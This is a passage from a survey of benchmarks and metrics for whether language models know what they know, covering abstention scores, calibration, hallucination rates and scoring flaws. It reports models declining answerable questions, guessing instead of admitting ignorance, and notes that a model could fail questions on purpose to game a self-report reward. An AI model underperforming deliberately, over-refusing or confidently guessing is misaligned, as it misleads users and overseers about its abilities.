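If the model in the example abstains whenever its confidence is below 80%, it answers seven questions, five of them correctly. Precision when answering, also known as reliable accuracy, is the share of the model's answers that are correct, here 5/7 = 0.71. Without abstention it would be 0.60. A model could score 1 by answering only one question it was sure of, so this score needs to appear next to coverage, the share of questions that the model answers (here 0.70).

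*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) and *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) calculate abstention accuracy as the share of all questions on which the model either gives a correct answer or withholds a wrong one. In the example, this is (5 + 2)/10 = 0.70. A strong model can score well without self-knowledge. If it gets 95% of questions right, it scores 0.95 by never abstaining.

The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) and the benchmark *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) use the same name for a different score. They give credit for abstaining only on questions labelled for abstention, which in the Arctic benchmark are those where none of the listed options is correct. If all ten questions in the example have answers, all three abstentions count as failures and the score drops to 5/10 = 0.50. This version tests whether a model recognises unanswerable questions and, like SelfAware, penalises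 it for admitting that it doesn't know the answer to an answerable one.

F1 on unknown questions combines abstention precision and recall. In the example, the unknown questions are the four that the model gets wrong. Precision is the share of abstentions that fall on unknown questions, here 2/3. Recall is the share of unknown questions on which the model abstains, here 2/4. F1 is 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall), or 0.57. But a model that abstained on all ten questions would also have an F1 of 0.57, with a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1.

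F1 also depends on the share of questions that are unknown to the model. Suppose a model abstains on half of its unknown questions and on one in six of the others, as in the example. Its F1 is 0.57 if 40% of the questions are unknown, 0.33 if 10% are, and 0.64 if 70% are. This makes it hard to compare results from different tests. It also affects comparisons between models on a single test, because a stronger model has fewer unknown questions. On SelfAware, where 31% of the questions are unanswerable, a model that declined every question would get an F1 of 0.47.

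*AbstentionBench* focuses on recall, on the grounds that the models it tested rarely abstained when they should have answered. Without that check, a model could get a high recall score by refusing every question.

The choice of threshold can also decide the result. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that the median model in the Atlas stated at least 90% confidence on 91% of the questions, so abstaining below 50% would reject almost no answers. At a threshold of 50%, 24 of the 33 models failed a basic check of whether low confidence identifies errors, while 28 or 29 passed at thresholds between 90% and 95%.

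Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by plotting accuracy against the share of questions answered at every possible threshold. But a model that uses only a few distinct confidence values leaves large gaps between the points on the curve. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared two ways of filling these gaps and found that repeated sampling ranked as the best source of confidence under one method and the worst under the other.

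### When a strong model makes few errors

AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so it is unreliable when there are few wrong ones. If a model makes one error in 100 questions, its AUROC depends entirely on where that answer ranks in confidence. The AUROC is 1 if the error has the lowest confidence and 0 if it has the highest.

Current models can make too few errors for their AUROC to be measured precisely. Cacioli split the Atlas questions into six subject areas, with up to 250 questions in each, and 28 of the 198 AUROC scores rested on fewer than ten errors. More than a third of the scores had 95% intervals wider than 0.25, which is half the distance between chance and a perfect score. Adding more questions helps only if the model gets some of them wrong. When GLM-5 answered the same 598 questions again three months later, 98.5% of its answers were marked the same as before, but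 its AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.76.

### When a question has several right answers

Answer consistency has a different weakness. It can give too low a confidence when a question has several correct answers, which *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with headache drugs. Asked 20 times for the active ingredient in Tylenol, a model replies "acetaminophen" 18 times, which gives a confidence of 0.9. Asked 20 times for an over-the-counter headache drug, it replies "acetaminophen" six times and "ibuprofen" twelve times. It is again right 18 times out of 20, but agreement with "acetaminophen" is only 0.3.

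The MACE benchmark tests how much the number of right answers to a question affects measurements of self-knowledge. It has 12,000 questions on six topics, including awards, rivers and languages, with equal numbers of questions that have one, two, four and six right answers. The questions come from the same templates and may differ only in a detail such as the range of years, for example when the model has to name one person who won a given award between two dates.

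| LLaMA-3.1-70B on MACE | One right answer | Six right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 61.7% |
| Answer consistency | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| Stated confidence | 94.8% | 92.3% |

When questions had more correct answers, the model answered correctly more often but less consistently. Its consistency fell almost three times as much as that of the 8-billion-parameter model in the same family. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more of the correct answers and so alternate among them. If so, this measure gives models lower scores for having learned more. The model's stated confidence barely changed and was far too high throughout.

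One proposed method adds up the probabilities of the different answers the model gives, so that support for acetaminophen and ibuprofen, for example, counts together. It gave the best results on a mix of questions with different numbers of right answers.

### Does a model do equally well in every format?

The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery has 524 items, most of which offer two choices. In one, the model must pick the larger of 0.000999 and 0.00100. Cacioli's main score is the withdrawal rate on wrong answers minus the withdrawal rate on right ones. If the model in the ten-question example withdrew its three answers at 60%, it would score 2/4 − 1/6 = 0.33. A model that keeps all its answers scores zero, as does one that withdraws them all, although the two problems need different remedies.

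*Screen Before You Interpret* therefore looks at the two rates separately. The corrected version, from November 2026, finds that 15 of the 20 models withdrew wrong answers measurably more often than right ones. DeepSeek R1 failed because it withdrew nearly all its answers. The evidence for the other four was inconclusive. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, but the test needs at least 35 errors to establish that a model keeps nearly all its wrong answers, even if it keeps every one.

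All 20 models also took part in the Atlas, and Cacioli found that those that did well on the battery did not tend to give more informative confidence ratings. The rank correlation between the models' AUROCs on the battery (from the keep-or-withdraw and betting choices together) and their AUROCs for stated confidence was 0.00. DeepSeek R1's withdrawals were useless as a filter, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.77. Gemma 3 12B's withdrawals tracked its errors, but its stated confidence was near chance, with an AUROC of 0.51.

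The Atlas used MMLU questions and the battery used its own, so this comparison cannot show that the format alone made the difference. Noise in the Atlas is an unlikely explanation, because stated-confidence scores on two separate samples of MMLU questions had a correlation of 0.88. The battery's results are less certain, because nobody has repeated it, and when Cacioli drew random halves of its items, only six of the 20 models got the same verdict at least 90% of the time. Whatever the cause, a good result on one of these tests is no reason to expect a good result on the other.

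### Values the models never gave

Some apparent failures of self-knowledge come from the software that processes the answers. In the first version of the Atlas, GPT-oss-120B left out its confidence in 980 of its 1,500 answers, and the parser, the program that extracts answers from the text, filled in 50 each time. With these values included, the model's confidence seemed to vary widely but was almost unrelated to its accuracy (AUROC 0.53), which Cacioli described as a distinct kind of failure.

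Most of those answers were correct, so the parser had ranked hundreds of correct answers below the model's confident errors. Cacioli withdrew the finding in the second version, along with a conclusion about training and model size that was based on it. The AUROC on the remaining 518 answers was 0.80. This figure may not hold for the full set, because the model left out its confidence more often in some subjects than in others, so the remaining answers are not a random sample.

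A similar error affected the battery. DeepSeek R1 declined to answer 71 of the 72 questions that required a written answer, but the software recorded each refusal as a wrong answer that the model had kept and bet on. R1 therefore seemed to keep its wrong answers and withdraw its right ones. Cacioli has also retracted this result. The grading of these questions was unreliable too. About half of the answers marked wrong were correct, including (1+√5)/2, which was rejected because the answer key had "golden ratio".

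Grading errors can distort comparisons between models even when the confidence values are genuine. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli graded answers with a program that often failed to recognise a correct answer inside a longer sentence. It missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Before the correction, ranking the four models by accuracy gave exactly the reverse order of ranking them by how informative their confidence appeared to be. Afterwards, the rank correlation weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on one set of questions and was 0.00 on the other.

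## Does a model know which facts it has memorised?

To tell whether it can give a memorised answer, a model only has to judge whether it can retrieve a single fact. The main difficulty for researchers is showing that this judgement depends on the model's own memory rather than on surface features of the question.

### Training a model to predict whether it knows

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know", before answering a question. For each question in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they sampled 30 answers from the model. If 20 were correct, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data. They gave the model an extra output, separate from its word predictions, and trained it to predict the labels from the question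 alone.

On new trivia questions, the largest model (52 billion parameters) had an AUROC of 0.86, and its estimates were well calibrated. The estimates also rose when the prompt contained the answer, although the model's training had included only questions without accompanying text. For example, it estimated an 18% chance that it could correctly say which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and a 78% chance when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. The skill transferred less well to some other tasks. On a story-completion test, the AUROC was 0.61 and the estimates were far too low until Kadavath and colleagues trained the model on that task too.

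A model could predict which trivia questions it can answer by learning which subjects are obscure, without any information about its own memory. Kadavath and colleagues tested for this with two models of the same size and design that had trained on different text. They looked at the questions that only one model answered correctly, 650 for model A and 826 for model B. Model A's average estimate of its chance of being right was 46% on the questions that only A got right, and 41% on those that only B got right. Model B's averages were 48% on its own questions and 41% on A's. A general sense of difficulty would not make each model more confident on its own questions, but the differences are only five and seven points.

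Each model was also trained to predict the other's results. B predicted its own successes better than A predicted them (AUROC 0.87 against 0.85), but the two were equally good at predicting A's successes (0.86). Much of what they learned therefore probably applied to both models, such as how often a subject comes up in ordinary text.

### Unanswerable questions as a test of memory

A year later, Yin and colleagues used SelfAware to test models without any special training. They took its unanswerable questions from websites such as Quora. In a sample of 100, matters of taste, open scientific questions and philosophical questions each made up about a quarter. The rest were about imagined futures or were sums with too many unknowns. For the answerable questions, they chose the ones closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones, which makes the topic a less useful clue to whether a question can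 be answered. A program counted a reply as an abstention if part of it closely resembled a stock phrase such as "The answer is unknown".

GPT-4 did best of the models, with an F1 of 75%, while two human volunteers averaged 85%. Both figures come from samples of 100 questions, of which only about 31 were probably unanswerable, so the gap is uncertain.

A bigger problem is that F1 penalises honest refusals. A model that could answer 43% of the answerable questions, as GPT-4 could, and declined all the others would have perfect self-knowledge but an F1 of only about 61%. GPT-4 scored higher, so its score is weak evidence of whether it knew what it had memorised. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and newer tests, such as the one by Ren and colleagues, score flawed questions separately from gaps in the model's own knowledge.

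### Events after the end of training

A model cannot have memorised an event that happened after its training. *Do Large Language Models Know When They Lack Knowledge?* (2026) uses this to build a dataset named Honesty, with 502 questions about events between October and December 2024, such as who won Best Actor at the 59th Golden Bell Awards. Another 681 questions come from the answerable part of SelfAware, and the study assumes that models can answer them. This assumption is doubtful, because GPT-4 answered 43% of SelfAware's answerable questions correctly.

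When given only the question, the eight models almost never replied that they didn't know the answer. Telling them to say so when they lacked the knowledge raised F1 to 78% for GPT-4o, 68% for DeepSeek-V3 and 58% for Llama-2-7B-chat. A model that gave this reply to every question would score 60%, so Llama's result is no evidence of self-knowledge. Llama reached 82% when the prompt included worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, but only 56% when the examples left out the reasoning.

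The wording of the request also had a large effect. Llama scored 67% with one yes-or-no format, but only 10% when asked whether it knew the answer or needed more information. These are all older models (Llama 2 came out in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2024), so the scores don't show how current models would do.

It is also unclear what the models detected. All the unknown questions concern late 2024, while the known ones come from much older collections. The researchers removed questions that left the year unclear, because a model might have known the answer for an earlier year. A model could score well by declining anything that seemed recent, without checking whether it had the answer. The step-by-step prompts may have encouraged this, since the researchers credit them with helping models notice questions outside their time range.

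Honesty has no control for this shortcut. One control would be to add questions about obscure facts from before the end of training, which a model also doesn't know but can't identify as unknown from their dates. Another would be to add questions about late 2024 that a model can answer, such as where a long-planned event was due to take place. Without either control, the results show that the models could recognise some questions they couldn't answer when told to check, but not that they detected a gap in memory.

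### Invented names and real gaps

In *Know2Guess*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 867 real questions from public collections and 213 questions with no supported answer. Most of the 213 are about invented things, such as the winner of a "Valewick Medal" for a radio series, and the rest leave out information needed to answer them.

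The two best models nearly always declined the questions with no supported answer. They rarely declined real questions, even though they got about half of them wrong.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Mistral-Small-3.2-24B |
|---|---|---|
| Declined, no supported answer | 92% | 94% |
| Real questions: correct | 419 | 383 |
| Real questions: wrong | 399 | 453 |
| Real questions: declined | 49 | 31 |

Qwen3.5-9B declined only 11% of the 448 real questions it did not answer correctly. For Mistral, the figure was 6%. Qwen3-8B declined every question with no supported answer, but it also declined 36% of the real ones, so declining more often was not a solution by itself. The benchmark counts every refusal of a real question as unnecessary, even if the model would have answered it incorrectly.

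Even the high rates in the first row may have little to do with memory. Meng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words and letter sequences in 120 of the questions. It had no factual knowledge, but it separated the two groups of test questions with an AUROC of 0.98, partly because words like "observatory" and "festival" were more common in the invented ones. The prompt also mattered, as Llama-3-8B declined 11% of the questions with no supported answer under the standard instructions and 73% under a more compact version, although its memory was the same both times.

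To try to account for overlap between the benchmark and training data, Meng and colleagues also labelled each real question as low, medium or high risk, based on its phrasing, how well known the subject is and how predictable the answer is. They then compared high-risk and low-risk questions of the same type and topic. They could match only ten questions in each group, and the differences in accuracy ranged from −10 to +10 percentage points depending on the model. With looser matching, Mistral scored 9 or 42 points higher on high-risk questions, depending on the matching criteria. These comparisons cannot show whether overlap affects the results, and the risk labels are guesses about what the models have seen.

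### Does a model know how much it remembers?

Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, avoided this uncertainty by writing the training data themselves. They generated diaries of one to eight entries for fictitious people and trained models on each entry as a separate document. They then asked the models to recall all of one person's entries in order. The models were trained on this recall task for 90% of the diarists. For the other 10%, they were trained only on the entries themselves.

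An answer counted as correct only if it had the right number of entries and no mistakes. If Tom wrote three entries, a model that stops after two has left one out, and a model that continues to a fourth has made one up. The model can't infer the number from the question, because only the name changes from person to person. This makes the experiment a cleaner test of memory than those that use unanswerable or recent questions.

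Small models tended to recall a random number of entries, while larger ones, given enough diaries to train on, learned to stop after the right number. With 32,000 diarists, the 125-million-parameter OPT model gave a perfect answer for 92% of the test diarists. The smallest Flan-T5 model managed 13%, about the one in eight that a model would get if it remembered the text perfectly but picked the number of entries at random.

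Flan-T5 models were almost perfect when Prato and colleagues merged each person's entries into a single document. So they could memorise the text, but they had difficulty gathering pieces they had learned separately. For models in general, accuracy did not fall as the number of entries rose from one to eight.

Stopping in the right place is a modest form of self-knowledge. The model never has to output the number of entries it has memorised, and it may stop only because it can recall no further entry. It was also trained on thousands of examples of this exact task, and the repeated training may have damaged its other abilities, which the experiment did not measure. The experiment does not show that a chatbot knows how much it has memorised about, for example, the Apollo programme.

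### Asking "do you know this?"

A more direct approach is to ask the model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) used each TriviaQA question in two separate conversations with a model. In one, they asked for the answer, and in the other, whether the model knew it. Because the conversations were separate, the model could not base its "yes" on an answer it had just given.

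Park and colleagues scored the replies with a version of d′, calculated as Φ⁻¹(h) − Φ⁻¹(f). Here h is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model said it knew the answer, f is the same share for wrongly answered questions, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model whose replies are unrelated to its accuracy scores 0, however often it says yes. They describe a score of about 1 as moderate. The two "yes" columns below are calculated from the accuracy and error rates they report.

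| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B after training | 51% | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |

Gemini's replies about whether it knew the answer matched its results on 91% of the questions, but always replying yes would have matched on 93%. All three large commercial models replied yes for more than half of the questions they got wrong.

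The last row shows the effect of training a model on its self-reports. Park and colleagues made many copies of the model, each with small random changes to its parameters, and scored every copy on both conversations. A copy got one point for a correct answer and one for an accurate report of whether it knew. They then moved the original model's parameters towards those of the best copies and repeated the process. The point for a correct answer is necessary because otherwise a model could get every question wrong on purpose and truthfully deny knowing the answers.

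Some of the improvement carried over to a format the model had not practised. When Qwen2.5 3B could reply "I don't know" instead of answering, its choice of whether to answer matched its accuracy on 78% of questions, up from 60% before the training. This makes it less likely that the model had only learned to handle one prompt.

Park and colleagues also wanted to rule out that the model was judging how familiar a subject sounded. They taught a smaller model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, half of a set of questions and answers about fictional events, then trained it to report what it knew using only TriviaQA questions. Its d′ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65. Since the events were invented, it could not have relied on their fame. But it may have recognised questions it had trained on, without checking whether it could retrieve the answers. That would still be information about its own training,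 and not just about how hard the questions were.

### How much frontier models know, and how often they guess

Everyday use depends on whether a model declines to answer when it lacks a fact, and one large test of the most capable models penalises those that don't. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 short questions on 42 professional and academic topics. One question is about the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. The instructions tell the model that it is better to admit it doesn't know than to give a wrong answer.

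The main score, the Omniscience Index, is 100 × (c − i)/N, where c is the number of correct answers, i the number of wrong ones and N the number of questions. Declining to answer scores zero. An answer with probability p of being correct adds 2p − 1 to c − i on average, so answering raises the expected score only if p is above one half. A second score, the hallucination rate, is i/(N − c), the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. The rest of those questions are ones it declined or answered partly correctly.

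When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. Scores have since risen steeply. In the table, the percentage of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the index, and the hallucination rate is calculated from that percentage. Rounding could shift the rates by a few points.

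| Model | Accuracy | Index | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 5 | 31% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 16 | 40% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 33 | 22% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |

A model can score better by guessing less. In results from Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered no more questions correctly than Gemini 3 Pro, but its index was twice as high because it gave far fewer wrong answers. GPT-5.5 answered the most questions correctly when Artificial Analysis first ranked it, but its index was lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's because it guessed so often.

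Higher scores can also come from knowing more. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the latest ranking from Artificial Analysis, has more than twice the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.1. But when it doesn't have the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time, about as often as Opus 4.1 did. Its predecessor Fable 5.1, which Artificial Analysis had ranked just behind GPT-6 Astra, guessed more often than either. Most of the index's rise from 5 to 67 therefore comes from greater knowledge rather than from declining to answer more often.

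The hallucination rates of strong and weak models are not fully comparable, because they cover different questions. Fable 5.2 answered all but 21% of the questions correctly, and the remainder may include many where it has memorised a mistake or confuses two similar facts. Such errors could be harder for the model to notice than having no memory of the fact at all.

A low hallucination rate does not prove self-knowledge either, because it does not count the questions a model declined but could have answered correctly. In an earlier ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and its index of zero would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested in 2025.

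SimpleQA Verified shows how much this omission can matter. The original SimpleQA, from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), has 4,326 short questions, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) removed near-duplicates and faulty answers in *SimpleQA Verified* and kept 1,000 questions.

| Model | Questions attempted | Correct, of all questions | Correct, of those attempted |
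|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 55% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 51% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36% | 19% | 54% |

Claude Opus 4 declined nearly two thirds of the questions, and the table doesn't show how many of those it would have got right. If it would have got almost all of them wrong, it was good at recognising what it had not memorised. But if it would have got half of them right, declining them did not improve its accuracy, because no more than half of the answers it did give were correct.

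The benchmark's main score, an F1 that combines the last two columns, does not establish whether a model knows which facts it has memorised. It equals 2c/(1 + t), where c is the share of all questions answered correctly and t is the share attempted. Another guess raises this score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an F1 of 56%, that threshold was 28%, compared with 50% on AA-Omniscience. A model that follows its confidence perfectly should therefore guess more on SimpleQA Verified than on AA-Omniscience.

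More recent results on this benchmark are mainly about knowledge. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, but these figures do not show how either model behaved when it lacked the answer. The research group Epoch AI reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has told models not to abstain and has retired the earlier scores. This gives a fairer comparison of what models have memorised, but removes the option to abstain, which could show whether they know what they have memorised.

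## Does a model know whether it understands something or only remembers it?

Suppose a model can recite that matrolene slows a liver enzyme, but answers wrongly when a user asks whether a patient on matrolene will clear another medicine faster or slower. A model with self-knowledge would be confident that it could state the fact and doubtful that it could apply it. A direct test would have the model predict whether it can apply the concept, and then have it try. Few researchers have done this. Most instead look for contradictions between what a model can state and what it can do, or between two of its judgements about the same ability.

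### Answering questions the model wrote itself

Someone who writes a question and its solution should be able to answer that question later. *Can I understand what I create?* (Tan, Wei and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to seven models. Each model wrote a text with a known property and then answered a question about that property in a separate conversation. In most tasks the researchers fixed the answer in advance, for instance by asking for a paragraph of exactly 56 words. The score is (1/n) Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = âᵢ], the share of n texts for which the later answer âᵢ matches the original answer aᵢ.

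| What the model wrote | What it had to answer later | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paragraph of a set length | How many words does it have? | 3% | 0% |
| The name of a celebrity born on a given date | Was this person born on that date? | 71% | 65% |
| A maths problem with a given answer | Does this answer fit the problem? | 24% | 88% |
| A program with a given output | What does it output? | 8% | 16% |

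The scores do not reflect ability. Llama 2 solved only 24% of a standard set of school maths problems, but it accepted the answers to its own problems far more often than GPT-4 did. A model could score well on that task by usually replying yes. When Tan and colleagues altered the answers so they no longer fitted, GPT-4 scored 99% and Llama 2 scored 52%, so GPT-4 had apparently rejected most answers, whether original or altered. On the birthday task, each model's scores for original and altered dates add up to roughly 100%, as they would if the replies did not depend on the date.

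The test counts a mismatch as a failure even when the model was right to reject its earlier answer, as GPT-4 would be if it wrote a problem whose answer was not really 10 cm and later rejected 10 cm. Tan and colleagues checked writing and answering separately only for word counts, where GPT-4 wrote the requested number of words 8% of the time and never counted them correctly. Telling the models to act as counting experts raised Mistral 7B's score from 0% to 63%, although it still neither wrote nor counted the right number of words. The model had started to include the requested number in its paragraphs, where it could read that number later.

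In the version closest to an exam, the models read computer science questions from MMLU, wrote similar questions with answers, and then tried to solve the questions they had written. GPT-4 agreed with its own answers on 75% of its questions, not far below its 81% accuracy on the originals. Tan and colleagues call this score self-knowledge, but it measures whether the answer a model wrote with a question matches the one it gave when solving it. The models are old, and none was asked to predict whether it would succeed.

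### Stating a concept and using it

A person who defines a concept correctly can usually apply it, but Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that we can infer this less safely for models. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and write faulty haikus, so a few well-chosen questions expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept, but a model might do so and still misapply the concept in other cases. They call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake façades of Potemkin villages.

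They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. Even for concepts they had defined correctly, they misjudged about 28% of the examples shown to them, and failed 40% of requests to produce an example and 40% of requests to edit one. (Mancoridis and colleagues report the first figure as 0.55, because they double it so that 1 corresponds to guessing.)

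A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they cannot use, and that the experiment had no human comparison group. This is a fair objection to the claim that only models show this pattern. It matters less for self-knowledge, because a model that can define a concept but not use it can still be wrong about whether it understands the concept, whether or not people have the same problem.

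In the experiment most relevant to self-knowledge, each model wrote an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether the text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2%. Mancoridis and colleagues take contradictions as evidence that a model holds conflicting ideas of the concept, but a contradiction can also mean the model caught its own mistake. In one of their cases, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote words that did not rhyme, and then recognised the error. It could check its writing against a concept it had failed to apply, and a model needs this ability to judge accurately how confident to be in an answer it has already given.

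Reasoning models did not always do better. In another test, each model wrote new questions, answered them and graded the answers, including some with deliberate errors. Grades from o3-mini were wrong or contradicted its own answers 33% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-4o.

Later work complicates the contrast between knowing a definition and using it, because models' grasp of definitions can also be unreliable. According to *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), models notice when a term appears in the wrong context, but they often miss gaps in a definition and sometimes reject correct definitions.

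*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) attributes the gap between explaining a procedure and carrying it out to the way language models are built, but some of the gap depends on whether the model can reason first. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models judge whether an answer is acceptable with how well they list the acceptable answers. With reasoning off, GPT-5.1 was 26 percentage points better at judging than at listing on algorithmic tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 was 8 points better. With reasoning on, the gap closed for GPT-5.1 and nearly closed for Opus. A model that can recognise a right answer may therefore be wrong to predict that it can produce one, and the correct prediction depends on whether reasoning is on.

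### Setting limits and keeping to them

In *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) tested five models against limits the models had set themselves. Each model wrote tasks it considered feasible and tasks it considered infeasible, both close to the boundary between the two. The researchers removed malformed tasks, picked 400 of each kind and gave them back to the model that wrote them. The model then either did the task or declared it infeasible and chose a reason from a list. Kale and Nadadur group the reasons into five types of self-knowledge.

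| Type | Reasons a task may be infeasible | Confidence balance |
|---|---|---|
| Functional ceiling | Too little expertise, too much computation, illogical task | 0.90 |
| Contextual awareness | Missing or incoherent context | −0.35 |
| Identification of ambiguity | Vague task, no scientific consensus | −0.38 |
| Ethical integrity | Malicious or offensive request | 0.61 |
| Temporal perception | Unclear date, events after training | 0.26 |

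Confidence balance shows which verdict a model reverses more often. If o is the share of "feasible" tasks that it later calls infeasible, and c is the share of "infeasible" tasks that it later calls feasible, the balance is (o − c)/max(o, c). The table gives the average over the five models. On tasks that test the limits of their abilities, the models' reversals were nearly always from "feasible" to "infeasible". Kale and Nadadur call this overconfidence when writing the task, but that label is correct only if the second verdict is right.

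Their main score, accuracy, is the share of the 800 tasks on which the two verdicts agree. For an infeasible task, the verdicts must also agree on the reason. GPT-4o achieved the best result, 80%, with one style of prompt, and Mistral Large matched it with another. Kale and Nadadur conclude that even the best models misjudge their capabilities at least 20% of the time.

This overstates how often a model changes its verdict, because a model also loses a point if it calls a task infeasible both times but gives different reasons. The other scores include foresight, the share of tasks it first called infeasible that it rejects again for the same reason, and insight, the share of its later rejections that match the original verdict and reason. Averaged over both prompts, GPT-4o scored 78% on accuracy, 74% on foresight and 65% on insight. Together, these scores imply that it reversed its verdict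 on roughly 11% of the tasks and kept the verdict but changed the reason on about as many.

Consistent judgements can also be wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed writing a 200-word story as a feasible task. Every third word had to be an adjective, every seventh a compound, and no word could appear twice, among other rules. If the model called this feasible again and then wrote a story that broke the rules, its judgement would still pass the test. The same caution applies to *KnowRL* (2025), which trains models on tasks they propose themselves and rewards consensus in their feasibility judgements.

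### Does memorisation inflate self-knowledge?

A medical student who has memorised past cases may feel able to diagnose any similar patient but struggle when a case differs slightly. *Mirage of Mastery* (Kale and Nadadur, 2025) tested four models for the same effect. Each model wrote difficult tasks in science, technology, engineering and medicine that it judged feasible, then judged them feasible again in response to a separate prompt.

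The researchers made three changed versions of every task. Gemini 1.5 Flash swapped specialist terms for related ones, and Google Translate put the instructions into German, Spanish or French. A program then shifted the numbers in the data by about 15% and reordered any lists whose order did not matter. For example, a task about how quickly the kidneys clear 100 mg of one drug might become a German task about 115 mg of another. Each model tested could either solve a changed task or declare it infeasible. There were 34 original tasks in each field, and each model judged 408 changed tasks in total.

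The main score is called MIRAGE:

MIRAGE = (1/m) Σᵢ (1/n) Σⱼ 1[F(Pⱼ(τᵢ)) = 0]

Here τᵢ is one of m original tasks, Pⱼ(τᵢ) is one of its n changed versions, and F is 1 if the model calls a task feasible and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of changed tasks that the model refuses.

| MIRAGE score | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Mistral Large | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
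| Medicine | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Technology | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Engineering | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| All four fields | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models drew confidence from memorised problems and mistook it for an ability to reason. They single out science and medicine, where textbooks repeat standard terms and problem formats. Science scores are high for every model, but the pattern in medicine is less clear. It is Mistral's lowest-scoring field, and its average across the four models (0.61) is the same as technology's.

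#### A second score that can fall as refusals rise

SKEW measures disagreement within a set Sᵢ that contains the original task and its changed versions, t = n + 1 tasks in all:

SKEW = (1/m) Σᵢ [number of pairs in Sᵢ with different verdicts] / [t(t − 1)/2]

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both scored 0.51, Mistral Large 0.35 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.32. Kale and Nadadur read a higher score as poorer self-knowledge, but the score does not rise steadily with the number of changed verdicts. A set with the original task and three changed versions has six pairs. The model has already called the original feasible, so three pairs disagree if it refuses one changed version, four if it refuses two, and three if it refuses all three.

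| Changed versions refused | MIRAGE | Pairs that disagree | SKEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |

MIRAGE is a safer score to use than SKEW. A model that refuses all three versions gets the same SKEW as one that refuses a single version, and a lower SKEW than one that refuses two. Some of the published SKEW values also seem to be wrong. The table shows that SKEW is always at least half of MIRAGE, so Mistral's MIRAGE of 0.96 in science requires a SKEW of at least 0.48, but the reported value is 0.34. The overall SKEW scores for Mistral and Claude are also lower than the averages of their four fields, which are both about 0.42.

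#### What a refusal can and cannot show

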